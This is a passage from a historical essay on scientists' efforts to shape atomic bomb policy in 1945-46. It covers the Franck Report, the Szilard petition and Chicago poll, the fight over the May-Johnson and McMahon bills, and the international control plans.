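In a covering note, Compton objected that the report did not mention the many lives the bomb would probably save, and that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. He was wrong about the lives, which the Franck Report mentioned, arguing that the loss of trust might outweigh them. His other objection was fairer, since the report did not consider whether an explosion in a desert would frighten the world as much as a ruined city. Byers believes Compton meant to blunt the report's effect. The National Security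 Archive reads the note more kindly, as raising doubts while urging Stimson to study the report.

Stimson may never have read the Franck Report. His assistant George Harrison summarized its main arguments for him on 26 June, so Stimson probably knew the gist, but by then the Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its recommendation. Nobody appears to have suggested a demonstration to Truman. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, who could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction.

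The public first saw the report in May 1946, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. Manhattan Project censors had cut or changed several passages, some of them purely political. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered a sentence they had inked out in the original. It expressed a fear that a surprise attack might lead "other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany."

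### The Scientific Panel's reply

Stimson's office had asked the Scientific Panel for its opinion, and the Panel answered on 16 June in two pages that Oppenheimer signed for all four members. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) states that the first use of the bomb should help international relations, but also recognizes an obligation to use it to save American lives in the war with Japan.

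The Scientific Panel recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons, that the weapons might be ready during the war, and that it would welcome suggestions on how to cooperate.

The Panel then described a split among scientists. Those who wanted a demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted to use the weapons immediately to save American lives and thought this would improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel felt closer to the supporters of immediate use. It could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

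The Scientific Panel closed its answer by saying that its members were among the few citizens who had been able to think about the problems raised by atomic energy, but that as scientists they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems.

The disclaimer seems inconsistent with the rest of the reply. Advice to brief four governments is diplomatic advice, and the claim that a demonstration would not end the war is a forecast about Japanese politics. The four physicists did not have access to the intercepted Japanese telegrams that might have helped them make that forecast. They could have used physics to estimate how bright the explosion would be, how much ground it would flatten and how likely it was to fail, but the reply covers none of this. Franck's group had also denied speaking with authority on policy, but they gave their reasons at length,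 so a reader could judge them, while the Panel mostly gave conclusions.

The Panel's four members may also have been less united than their reply suggests. The physicist Karl Darrow wrote on 9 August that, by his friend Lawrence's account, Lawrence had favored a demonstration and the Panel had debated it for about an hour. Lawrence replied after the Japanese surrender that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. He remembered Oppenheimer arguing hardest that only the destruction of a city would be convincing.

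### Could a demonstration have worked?

Lawrence had raised the idea at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May. According to OSTI, the committee rejected it for fear that the bomb might be a dud, or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane. It also worried about losing the shock of surprise.

Most of these objections apply to an announced explosion over Japan, but the Franck Report proposed a demonstration in a desert or on an island. A site under American control would have had no prisoners and no enemy guns. A dud would have embarrassed the United States in front of foreign observers, but it could have tested a bomb privately first, as it did in New Mexico on 16 July. Yoshida and von Hippel point out that the Panel had changed the intended audience. Franck's group wanted to impress the allies and make an agreement easier, while the Panel asked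 only whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

A demonstration would also have used up a bomb when only two were nearly ready. But a third was due in the second half of August, and Groves expected to have more than ten by the end of November. The invasion of Japan was not due to begin until 1 November. A demonstration would probably have meant a delay of a week or two, during which people would have gone on dying in the war.

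It is much harder to judge whether a demonstration would have persuaded Japan's leaders. Yoshida and von Hippel considered a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometers across. The fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left no lasting evidence. They thought a forest within 50 kilometers of Tokyo was a more promising site. The flash would have been visible from the city, and burned and fallen trees over an area three kilometers wide would have shown the bomb's power. Hiroshima, by contrast, was 700 kilometers from Tokyo, and Japanese leaders were able to play down what had happened there. Even so, Yoshida and von Hippel say only that a forest demonstration might "possibly" have had as much effect. If the destruction of two cities did not by itself bring surrender,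 as some historians believe, an explosion that killed nobody could easily have failed too.

The Panel's phrase "no acceptable alternative" also left out options other than a demonstration. *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, points out that in the spring of 1945 it was not certain that either an invasion or the bomb would be needed to end the war. Some American commanders believed in June that blockade and conventional bombing could force a surrender. Szilard said in 1960 that the demonstration had not been the real issue. He thought threatening such violence to end a war was just as immoral as using it, and that the United States should have negotiated.

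### Ralph Bard's dissent

Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee. In a one-page memorandum to Stimson, *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (1945), he proposed warning Japan two or three days before using the bomb. He argued mainly on moral grounds, citing America's position as "a great humanitarian nation" and its people's sense of fair play.

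Bard also thought that Japan's government might be looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that after the Allied leaders' conference at Potsdam, American envoys meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast. The envoys could tell them about the bomb and the Soviet position, and pass on whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the emperor. Bard argued that nobody could predict the result and that the only way to find out was to try.

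Bard wrote this on 27 June, and Harrison sent it to Stimson the next day, so Bard avoided the trouble Franck had getting his report delivered. He also knew more about the diplomacy. The Franck Report does not mention the emperor, whose future was one of the main obstacles to surrender. Yet Bard's memorandum changed nothing either. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also took his case to Truman in person, but Bard later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial. Even Stimson failed to keep language in the Potsdam Declaration that would reassure the Japanese about their dynasty.

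### What the seats on the Panel gave

The four physicists got a far better hearing than Franck. They had talked with Stimson and General Marshall on 31 May, and the Interim Committee considered their reply within days and sided with them on 21 June. But the committee had decided on 1 June to recommend using the bomb, and Stimson had briefed Truman on 6 June, so the physicists were endorsing an existing decision. If they had recommended a demonstration, officials would have had to overrule their own chosen experts, which would have been more awkward than ignoring the Chicago scientists. That might have delayed the bomb's use, but it is hard to see it achieving much more, given how far the plans had advanced.

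Their endorsement was useful to the government, and Stimson (1947) quoted it in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* when he defended the bombing to the public. Compton, at least, seems to have believed what he endorsed. Byers cites a 1946 essay in which Compton wanted a world police force armed with atomic bombs. She finds Oppenheimer's sympathies unclear.

Their seats on the Scientific Panel also gave the four scientists a say in planning later atomic work. In July the Interim Committee (1945) considered asking them for a detailed study of the future research and development program.

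Their advice to tell the Soviet Union had some effect. On 6 June Stimson and Truman had planned to say nothing to the Soviets until a test succeeded, and to ask for concessions in Eastern Europe and Manchuria in return for any partnership. On 21 June the Interim Committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin at Potsdam about the weapon. Harrison reminded Stimson that many scientists wanted this, whether or not they supported the Franck Report. Stimson raised the idea with Truman on 3 July and suggested telling Stalin that the bomb could become a force for peace with proper agreements.

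Bohr had wanted talks with the Soviet Union about the bomb a year earlier, and the Panel had wanted to invite suggestions for cooperation. At Potsdam, Truman only briefly mentioned a new weapon to Stalin. He did not say that it was atomic or ask how the two countries might cooperate. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the remark told him very little.

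## The Szilard petition and the Chicago poll, July 1945

By early July 1945 Leo Szilard no longer expected to change the decision to use the bomb. He had helped write the Franck Report, which based its case on American interests, and he thought the Interim Committee had already made up its mind. When the Army then stopped the Chicago scientists from telephoning Los Alamos, he guessed that a test was near. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the scientists could now only put their moral opposition on record. He wrote a petition to President Truman and sent it to every group leader at the Met Lab. Army officers accused him of breaking secrecy by revealing that a bomb existed. He replied that the Constitution, which he had been required to learn as a naturalized citizen, gave him the right to petition.

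### The two texts

In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July and printed as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war." He called them "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities." He added that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods the American public had condemned when Germany used them on England, and that atomic bombs would take the world much further in that direction.

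The draft's closing request to Truman left out an exception that Szilard had made earlier in the text. He had written that the United States should not use the bomb, "at least not unless" it had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. If Japan refused, the United States might have to re-examine its position.

Fifty-nine people signed. Szilard remembered about 53 signers, including all the leading physicists and many leading biologists, but conspicuously few chemists. When he went to the chemistry department to find out why, the chemists told him that all that mattered was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. Szilard said he knew this kind of argument from Germany, where people had told him that opposing the Nazis would do little good and would only lose them their influence. The comparison was unfair because the chemists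 were counting other people's lives, while the Germans he described were protecting their own positions.

Some of the staff offered to sign a milder text, so Szilard wrote one. In the version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to decide himself whether to use the bombs, in light of his moral responsibilities. Szilard cut the passages about annihilating cities and about the air raids. He added an argument that America's lead in atomic power carried an "obligation of restraint," and that violating it would make it harder for the country to bring the new weapons under control.

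Seventy people signed this version, including Szilard, who did not consider the increase significant. The change seems to have had a larger effect than the total shows, because about twenty of the 70 signers held posts in chemistry. If the first draft had really drawn so few chemists, the milder one must have gained many of them and lost some of the earlier signers.

In return, Szilard gave up the closing request of 3 July, which the government could not easily have claimed to have met. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, including a promise that Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives once they had disarmed. The Japanese government rejected the terms. They were hardly detailed, since they did not mention the emperor, but an official could still have argued that their publication and rejection had satisfied the petition's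 first request before the petition reached the Secretary of War's office.

Neither text called for a demonstration or for a warning about the bomb itself. Szilard explained to Arthur Compton on 19 July that the signers disagreed about demonstrations. Some feared that revealing the bomb early would start an arms race with Russia before the government had decided on a policy. Others thought that hiding it would make other countries distrustful. He had therefore limited the petition to the moral question, on which the signers could all agree.

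### Signatures at Chicago and Oak Ridge

The physicist Eugene Wigner, who signed at Chicago, took a copy of the petition to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had a pilot plant for making plutonium. The petition spread quickly there until military authorities stopped it, saying it hinted that the bomb was nearly finished.

Howard Gest, a young member of the chemistry division at Oak Ridge, signed the petition and forgot about it until the National Archives displayed a sheet of it in 1989. The exhibition mentioned only 70 signers, so he went looking for the rest. Gest reported in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that he had found 67 signatures from Oak Ridge, below a text quite different from Szilard's. The Oak Ridge signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction," and to give Japan time to consider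 the consequences of refusing to surrender. They argued that this would make the bomb more effective in the war and help prevent future wars. Their position was closer to the Franck Report than to Szilard's petition. Gest found no evidence that Szilard ever knew how many people at Oak Ridge had supported him.

The published counts differ partly because they cover different documents. For the final Chicago text, the list compiled from the archives has 70 names, a copy returned to Szilard in 1957 had 68, and both Compton and Gest gave 67. Szilard had asked people to sign two copies of the first draft. If he did the same with the final text, some may have signed only one copy. For Oak Ridge, the writer Peter Wyden gave 88, but Gest could find only 67 signatures on the sheets. Another 18 people signed a petition dated 13 July. Gest's total is about 152, or 155 with the longer Chicago list, and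 slightly lower if anyone signed more than one of the three documents. The 59 signatures of 3 July should not be added, because many of the same people presumably signed again two weeks later.

Gest's work shows how closely the signers were involved in the weapon they wanted to restrain. His group prepared intensely radioactive barium and had been shipping it since September 1944 to Los Alamos, which used it to test how the bomb's explosives behaved. He later received a certificate from Secretary Stimson, dated 6 August 1945, thanking him for work essential to producing the bomb.

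### Szilard's letter and Teller's refusal

Szilard sent the first draft to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the petition had little chance of influencing events, but thought it important for a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record." Many of them, he wrote, blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. He pointed out that those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by speaking, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people running the project. He also argued that the scientists had a greater responsibility because the public did not know there was a decision to make, so nobody outside the project could object.

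Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos and a friend of Szilard's from Hungary, refused to help. A transcript, *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (Teller, 1945), is dated 4 July, but the copy in Oppenheimer's papers is dated 2 July. Teller was answering an earlier conversation, so he may not have seen the covering letter when he wrote.

Teller wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no amount of protesting would "save our souls." He had joined because the problems interested him. If Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were right, he would stop working, but he did not think he would start protesting. He also doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to abolish war, which people might support once they understood what the next war would be like, and that "actual combat use might even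 be the best thing" for showing them.

Teller mainly argued that scientists were not entitled to a say in how the country used the bomb just because they happened to have built it. He thought the decision belonged to the people, and that scientists had a duty to get them the facts by ending secrecy as soon as the military situation allowed. Szilard could answer that, under this plan, the bomb would already have been dropped by the time the people knew about it, so they could judge only the next use.

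Many years later, according to the Nuclear Museum, Teller told the interviewer S. L. Sanger a different story. He said he had meant to circulate the petition at Los Alamos but Oppenheimer had talked him out of it, saying that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle. Teller said he was ashamed of having given up "the right intention."

Teller's letter to Szilard fits poorly with this account. Teller gave his reasons as his own and did not mention Oppenheimer. Wellerstein noted in *Martian perspectives* (2012) that Teller also sent Oppenheimer a copy, with a handwritten note saying he believed they agreed on the main points. Oppenheimer may well have spoken to him first, and the letter's argument about authority resembles the one Teller later attributed to Oppenheimer. But if Teller had dropped a protest reluctantly, he had no need to tell Szilard that bombing a real target might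 be best.

In his memoirs Teller concluded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about the political situation. He also thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the plan. Only insiders could have done that work. Wellerstein points out that the project put great effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into finding a way to use it to end the war without bloodshed. So in June, when the Scientific Panel ruled out a demonstration, it had no such study to draw on.

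### The poll

While the petition was circulating, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that section chiefs met with members of their groups one at a time and showed them a list of five options, and that each person put the number of the preferred option in an envelope. The Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division did not take part. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted, or 150 people.

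| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
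| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The 131 voters (87 percent) who chose options 1, 2 or 3 accepted that the United States might eventually use the bomb against Japan. The 127 (85 percent) who chose options 2 to 5 rejected going straight to the most effective military use. Both groups include the 108 people who chose option 2 or 3.

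Option 2 is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over a forest or a bay, with officers watching, or the bombing of a naval base or an arms factory. The phrase "before full use" doesn't rule out an attack, since one bomb on one target might count as less than full use. If all 69 people who chose option 2 had a harmless explosion in mind, only 23 of the 150 voters favored using the first bomb to attack a target. If they all meant a real attack, the number rises to 92, or 61 percent. On the loosest reading, even the actual bombing fits option 2, with Hiroshima as the demonstration and Truman's public call for surrender afterwards as the new chance, though Japan had only three days before the attack on Nagasaki.

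In 1945 and later, people combined the poll's options to suit their views. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the District Engineer of the Manhattan Project, combined options 1 and 2 and wrote in his memoirs that 61 percent had favored using the bomb "in a military setting." *U.S. News & World Report* combined options 2 and 3 in 1960 and found 72 percent for a demonstration. Compton told Nichols that option 2 matched his own preference. A month earlier, he and the other members of the Scientific Panel had seen no acceptable alternative to direct military use, so either he had changed his mind or he took a military demonstration to mean an attack. No option mentioned publishing surrender terms, so the poll did not test support for Szilard's petition.

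The poll probably took place on Thursday, 12 July 1945. The transcript of Daniels's memorandum dates it "Thursday afternoon, July 18," but 18 July was a Wednesday, and the nearest Thursdays were the 12th and the 19th. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July, and a transcriber could easily have misread a 2 as an 8. The scientists therefore voted without knowing whether the bomb would work, and several days before the petition was final.

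### From Chicago to Stimson's files

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House because he feared that officials would hold it until the war ended. Several people, especially James Franck, agreed with the petition but said they would sign only if it went through regular channels. Szilard gave in, which he later regretted, and handed the petition to Compton on 19 July, though Franck is not among its 70 signers.

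Compton kept the petition for five days, then passed it to Nichols on 24 July with the poll results and other papers, and urged him to hurry. American Diplomacy accuses Compton of adding highly opinionated summaries.

Nichols sent everything to General Groves the next day. He recommended forwarding the papers to Truman, partly because this would help keep scientists with political ideas inside "proper channels." He complained that Szilard had set off the other petitions, but he believed that the collection as a whole supported the existing plans for the bomb, and he cited the poll's figures for options 1 and 2 as evidence. The papers included a sealed envelope containing a copy of the petition with twelve signatures. Szilard had asked that it be opened only by the person authorized to open the President's mail.

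Nichols wrote to Groves on 25 July, the day the order to bomb Japanese cities went out. Groves kept the papers for a week. A messenger took them to Stimson's office on 1 August, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison put them in the secret file. Stimson had already returned from Potsdam, although some accounts explain the filing by placing him in Europe.

Gordon Arneson, the secretary of the Interim Committee, recorded in a memorandum of May 1946 the reasons for not sending the papers to the White House. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel. Forwarding the papers would therefore serve "no useful purpose," particularly as the President was out of the country. He described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the present war. That was roughly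 what Szilard had asked for on 3 July, but the petition in the file was the conditional version of 17 July.

Truman's absence was a poor excuse, and Arneson had reason to know it. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989), he described flying to Potsdam at the end of the conference to get Truman's approval of the statement announcing the bomb. When an officer in Paris told him that the destination had no landing lights, he telephoned James Byrnes, and the ground crew marked the field with drums of burning oil. He reached Truman's residence about half an hour before the party left. The argument about the Panel is stronger, since the Panel had told Stimson that scientists disagreed. But the Panel had sided against the people who later signed the petition, and its report came a month before the petition.

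When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified secret again. An intelligence officer explained to Szilard in a three-page letter, also stamped secret, that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project and that it had slowed the work. Szilard had wanted above all to put the scientists' opposition on record, but the government did not release the petition until 1957 or 1958.

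Szilard made a joke of the episode in a short story, "My Trial as a War Criminal," in which the Soviets occupy New York and prosecute him. He offers the petition in his defense, but the prosecutor gets it struck out on the grounds that Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

### Groves and the signers

Groves had been angry with Szilard since May, when Szilard visited Byrnes and, in Groves's view, gravely breached security by handing over a secret memorandum. On 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and Szilard's former employer at Oxford, to ask what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have accused him of violating the Espionage Act.

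Cherwell's answer, printed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), gave Groves nothing to use against Szilard. Cherwell wrote that Szilard had talked mostly about preventing an arms race and that his security had been "good to the point of brusqueness." When Cherwell asked about a point from their earlier work at Oxford, Szilard replied that he was no longer free to discuss it. Groves had written to Cherwell only a day after the petition's first draft, and the quarrel over Byrnes may explain his letter just as well as the petition does, though the letter is often treated as retaliation for the petition.

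The evidence about the other signers is suggestive but not conclusive. The petition's file contains two undated lists of them, probably from late 1945 and late 1946. Officials sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details in a note to Szilard's final text, concludes that officials used the lists for administrative retaliation. The lists show that officials kept track of the signers for more than a year, but the departure dates alone do not show who was forced out, since the project was shrinking and many people were returning to universities.

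The Nuclear Museum states that few signers continued in weapons work after the war, with many unable to get clearances and others refusing on moral grounds, but it gives no numbers for either group. Prominent signers could do well. Wigner, for example, became research director at Oak Ridge in 1946 and later sat on the General Advisory Committee. Szilard's assurance that signers risked only official displeasure may have been too optimistic for junior staff, who had much less protection.

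### What Truman understood

Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman never weighed the arguments for and against using the bomb, though historians long assumed he had, and that he did not understand the plans he let go ahead. In a review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Ross explains that Truman inherited a program that ran without him and was content to leave it to his subordinates.

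Truman intervened once before Hiroshima, backing Stimson's effort to remove Kyoto, the old capital, from the target list. Wellerstein thinks Truman mistook this for a choice between a city and a military base. Truman wrote in his journal at Potsdam that he and Stimson had agreed on a "purely military" target, soldiers and sailors rather than women and children. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* mentions further evidence, a sample announcement shown to Truman that named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein writes that Truman discovered on 8 August, two days after the attack, that Hiroshima was a city. The bombing of Nagasaki the next day also surprised him.

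This reading depends a good deal on gaps in the records. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, that he had found no contemporary evidence that Truman ever saw the final strike order. He acknowledged that some conversations must have gone unrecorded, and he presents his account as an interpretation. A skeptic could read the journal entry as Truman reassuring himself. But the Interim Committee had recommended targeting a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, and a president who heard only about the plant could easily have imagined a military target.

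If Wellerstein is right, Truman did not know that atomic bombs would be used on cities, and the first draft of the petition would have told him. In that draft, Szilard wrote of "the destruction of Japanese cities" and called atomic bombs a means of annihilating cities. He cut both passages from the final version, where he wrote only of "attacks on Japan" and mentioned cities only when describing the danger to all countries after the war. Truman could have read the final petition at Potsdam and still believed that the first bomb would fall on a military base.

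Gest regrets that the petition never reached Truman, but he agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that the project had too much momentum by 1945 for anyone to reverse it. Szilard had also expected the petition to fail. Truman would probably have asked Stimson and Byrnes about it, and both wanted to go ahead.

Still, Truman acted once he knew more. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and told his cabinet that he disliked the idea of killing "all those kids." If someone had told him plainly in late July that the targets were cities, he might have questioned the choice of Hiroshima. He might also have asked how soon the second bomb would follow, and, knowing the answer, could have delayed it while Japan's leaders considered the first.

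## Civilian control and the plan for international control, 1945 to 1946

Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and six days later the government released a general technical history of the project. Scientists could now argue about atomic policy in public, as long as they kept to what the government had published. Many campaigned openly over who would run the American program in peacetime, which Congress had to decide. Truman had to decide what to offer other countries, and Oppenheimer worked on that question from inside the government.

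### The May-Johnson bill

The Interim Committee had begun drafting a law in July 1945. Military lawyers wrote it with help from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, and General Groves assumed that Congress would pass it (Wellerstein 2013, *Liminal 1946*). Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October, and Truman urged Congress to act quickly.

The bill would have created a commission of nine part-time members, whom the President could not easily remove. A full-time administrator and deputy would run its daily business, and both could be military officers. The commission would own all raw materials, plants, patents and technical information connected with making fissionable material. According to the Department of Energy, a security violation could bring ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000.

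Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge had put up with Army control during the war but thought free exchange should now resume. They also worried that nobody could check the new commission. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a petition that Szilard brought to the House committee for the Chicago and Oak Ridge groups. The groups wrote that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism" because its own security rules could hide the policies that critics wanted to examine.

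Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer nevertheless found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. TIME's *Terribly More Terrible* describes him as supporting it "halfheartedly" and insisting that total control should not become the pattern for the future. He called scientists' gossip the lifeblood of physics.

Supporters of the bill could argue that delaying a law was worse than passing a flawed one. An open letter of 8 November in *Engineering and Science Monthly* (1945), a Caltech magazine, conceded that the bill might need substantial changes but said this should not prevent "prompt and decisive action." Its signers wanted international cooperation as much as the bill's opponents did. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had also spent months advising the officials behind the bill, and probably trusted them more than a young chemist at Oak Ridge did.

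### The scientists' lobby

May allowed a single day of hearings, on 9 October, at which Groves and Bush spoke for the bill. Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion." Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress, and May agreed to a second day.

On 18 October Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a Met Lab physicist, told the committee that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. A day later the *New York Times* correspondent's account of the scientists' attack was on its way abroad, and a New Zealand newspaper ran it under the heading *Atomic Energy*.

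Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Guilty Men*. They had little need to, because protests were flooding the House committee and it had already begun to rework the bill. Fermi, who accepted the bill, warned that scientists would be unable, rather than unwilling, to work for the government, in a remark quoted by the Nuclear Museum. He meant that research had to be free. Officials had reason to take this seriously because the wartime laboratories were already losing staff.

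In November the local groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It started with a small Washington office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and other groups with far more members joined the push for civilian control. In Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December, which gave the movement a regular publication.

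Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support after an aide, John Snyder, listed its faults. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, then got the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired and Condon advised. The senators spent weeks learning nuclear physics, and on 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill.

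The scientists cannot take all the credit. Wellerstein points out that McMahon saw a chance to make his name with the issue, and many Americans already distrusted a large peacetime army. McMahon also simplified the dispute by presenting it as civilian against military control, since the May-Johnson bill formally provided for civilian control too. But the scientists had seen that the bill's provisions could leave military officers in charge, and they had explained this to senators who knew almost nothing about the subject.

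### What the McMahon Act changed

McMahon's first draft stayed close to the scientists' views and strongly emphasized research and openness, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page on The President and the Bomb, a reference site about the control of American nuclear weapons. Groves opposed the draft because he thought its security provisions were weak and it left the bombs in civilian hands. He also wanted the commissioners to be part-time because he expected more eminent people to accept such posts.

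In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told the senators that a British physicist had passed on information about the Manhattan Project. Congress toughened the bill. The section "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information," and Vandenberg secured the liaison committee for the armed forces. The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 1 June, the House passed it 265 to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

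After control passed from the Army to civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept almost the entire stockpile in its custody under Truman, because officials feared that the military might use the weapons too soon. Beginning under Eisenhower, the armed forces gained custody of nearly all the weapons. The Atomic Energy Act did not say who could order their use.

The scientists lost the argument over secrecy. They had objected to ten years in prison under the May-Johnson bill, but the Act they helped bring about allowed the death penalty for the worst offenses. Its text hardly supports the National WWII Museum's claim that the scientists relaxed the limits on sharing scientific knowledge. Congress declared that the AEC should encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms," but it barred any exchange with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until both houses had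 declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb, and strengthened Britain's determination to build its own.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put "the common defense and security" above every other purpose and authorized the Atomic Energy Commission to make bombs. It did not slow weapons production, and Los Alamos went on building up a stockpile throughout the debate over the Act. The scientists had campaigned over who would run the program and how freely they could work in it, but they had not asked for fewer bombs. Many of them expected an international agreement to limit their number.

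### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes, who had turned Szilard away eight months earlier, set up a committee to prepare an American position for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Undersecretary of State Dean Acheson chaired it, and Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee gave the detailed work to a panel of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The other members were three business executives and Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist on the panel.

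Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos by then but was still an insider. In September 1945 he and the rest of the Scientific Panel had advised against pursuing the Super. He now taught the other consultants the physics they needed and became the main author of their plan. The consultants had to work out how to achieve international control. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that the government had already committed to this goal, so the consultants did not have to persuade anyone that it was desirable.

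Barnard and colleagues rejected the obvious method of control, in which every country would promise not to make bombs and would admit inspectors. A plant that produces fuel for electric power can also produce material for a bomb, so an inspector who found one would have to guess what its owners intended. Governments would compete to build such plants as long as they were allowed to own them. Only good scientists could do the inspecting well, and few of them would want to spend a career policing other people's work.

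The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or control the dangerous steps. It would run uranium and thorium mines, the plants that separated uranium-235 and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries and companies could do safer work under license, such as research with small reactors or the medical use of radioactive materials. Any uranium mine run by a country would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to determine its purpose.

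The Authority would also do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know more than anyone trying to cheat. It would spread its plants among different countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. Other governments would see a seizure and have time to respond. The report did not specify how they should respond, and it included no penalties.

Some of the licensed work would use "denatured" material, bomb material mixed with another form of the same element that spoils it for weapons and is hard to remove. When the public seized on this idea, Groves assembled leading project scientists to examine it. They concluded that denaturing could make a control system more flexible but could not provide enough safety by itself. The Department of State issued their findings on 9 April 1946.

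The plan owed much to earlier proposals. Met Lab scientists had called for an international organization in a July 1944 paper, "Prospectus on Nucleonics," and the Department of Energy traces the plan's basic philosophy to a paper that Bush and Conant gave Stimson two months later. Roosevelt never saw the Bush and Conant paper, but the government published the new plan on 28 March and sold copies for 20 cents.

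### Baruch and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan to the United Nations. The version he presented on 14 June 1946 kept the international authority but added penalties for violations, such as illegal possession of a bomb. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to use its United Nations veto to escape punishment. The consultants had deliberately avoided both subjects.

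Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, each following a further step in international control. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before any authority existed, and it refused to give up its veto. Neither side changed its position for six months. When the commission voted at the end of December, the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. By early 1947 the plan had failed.

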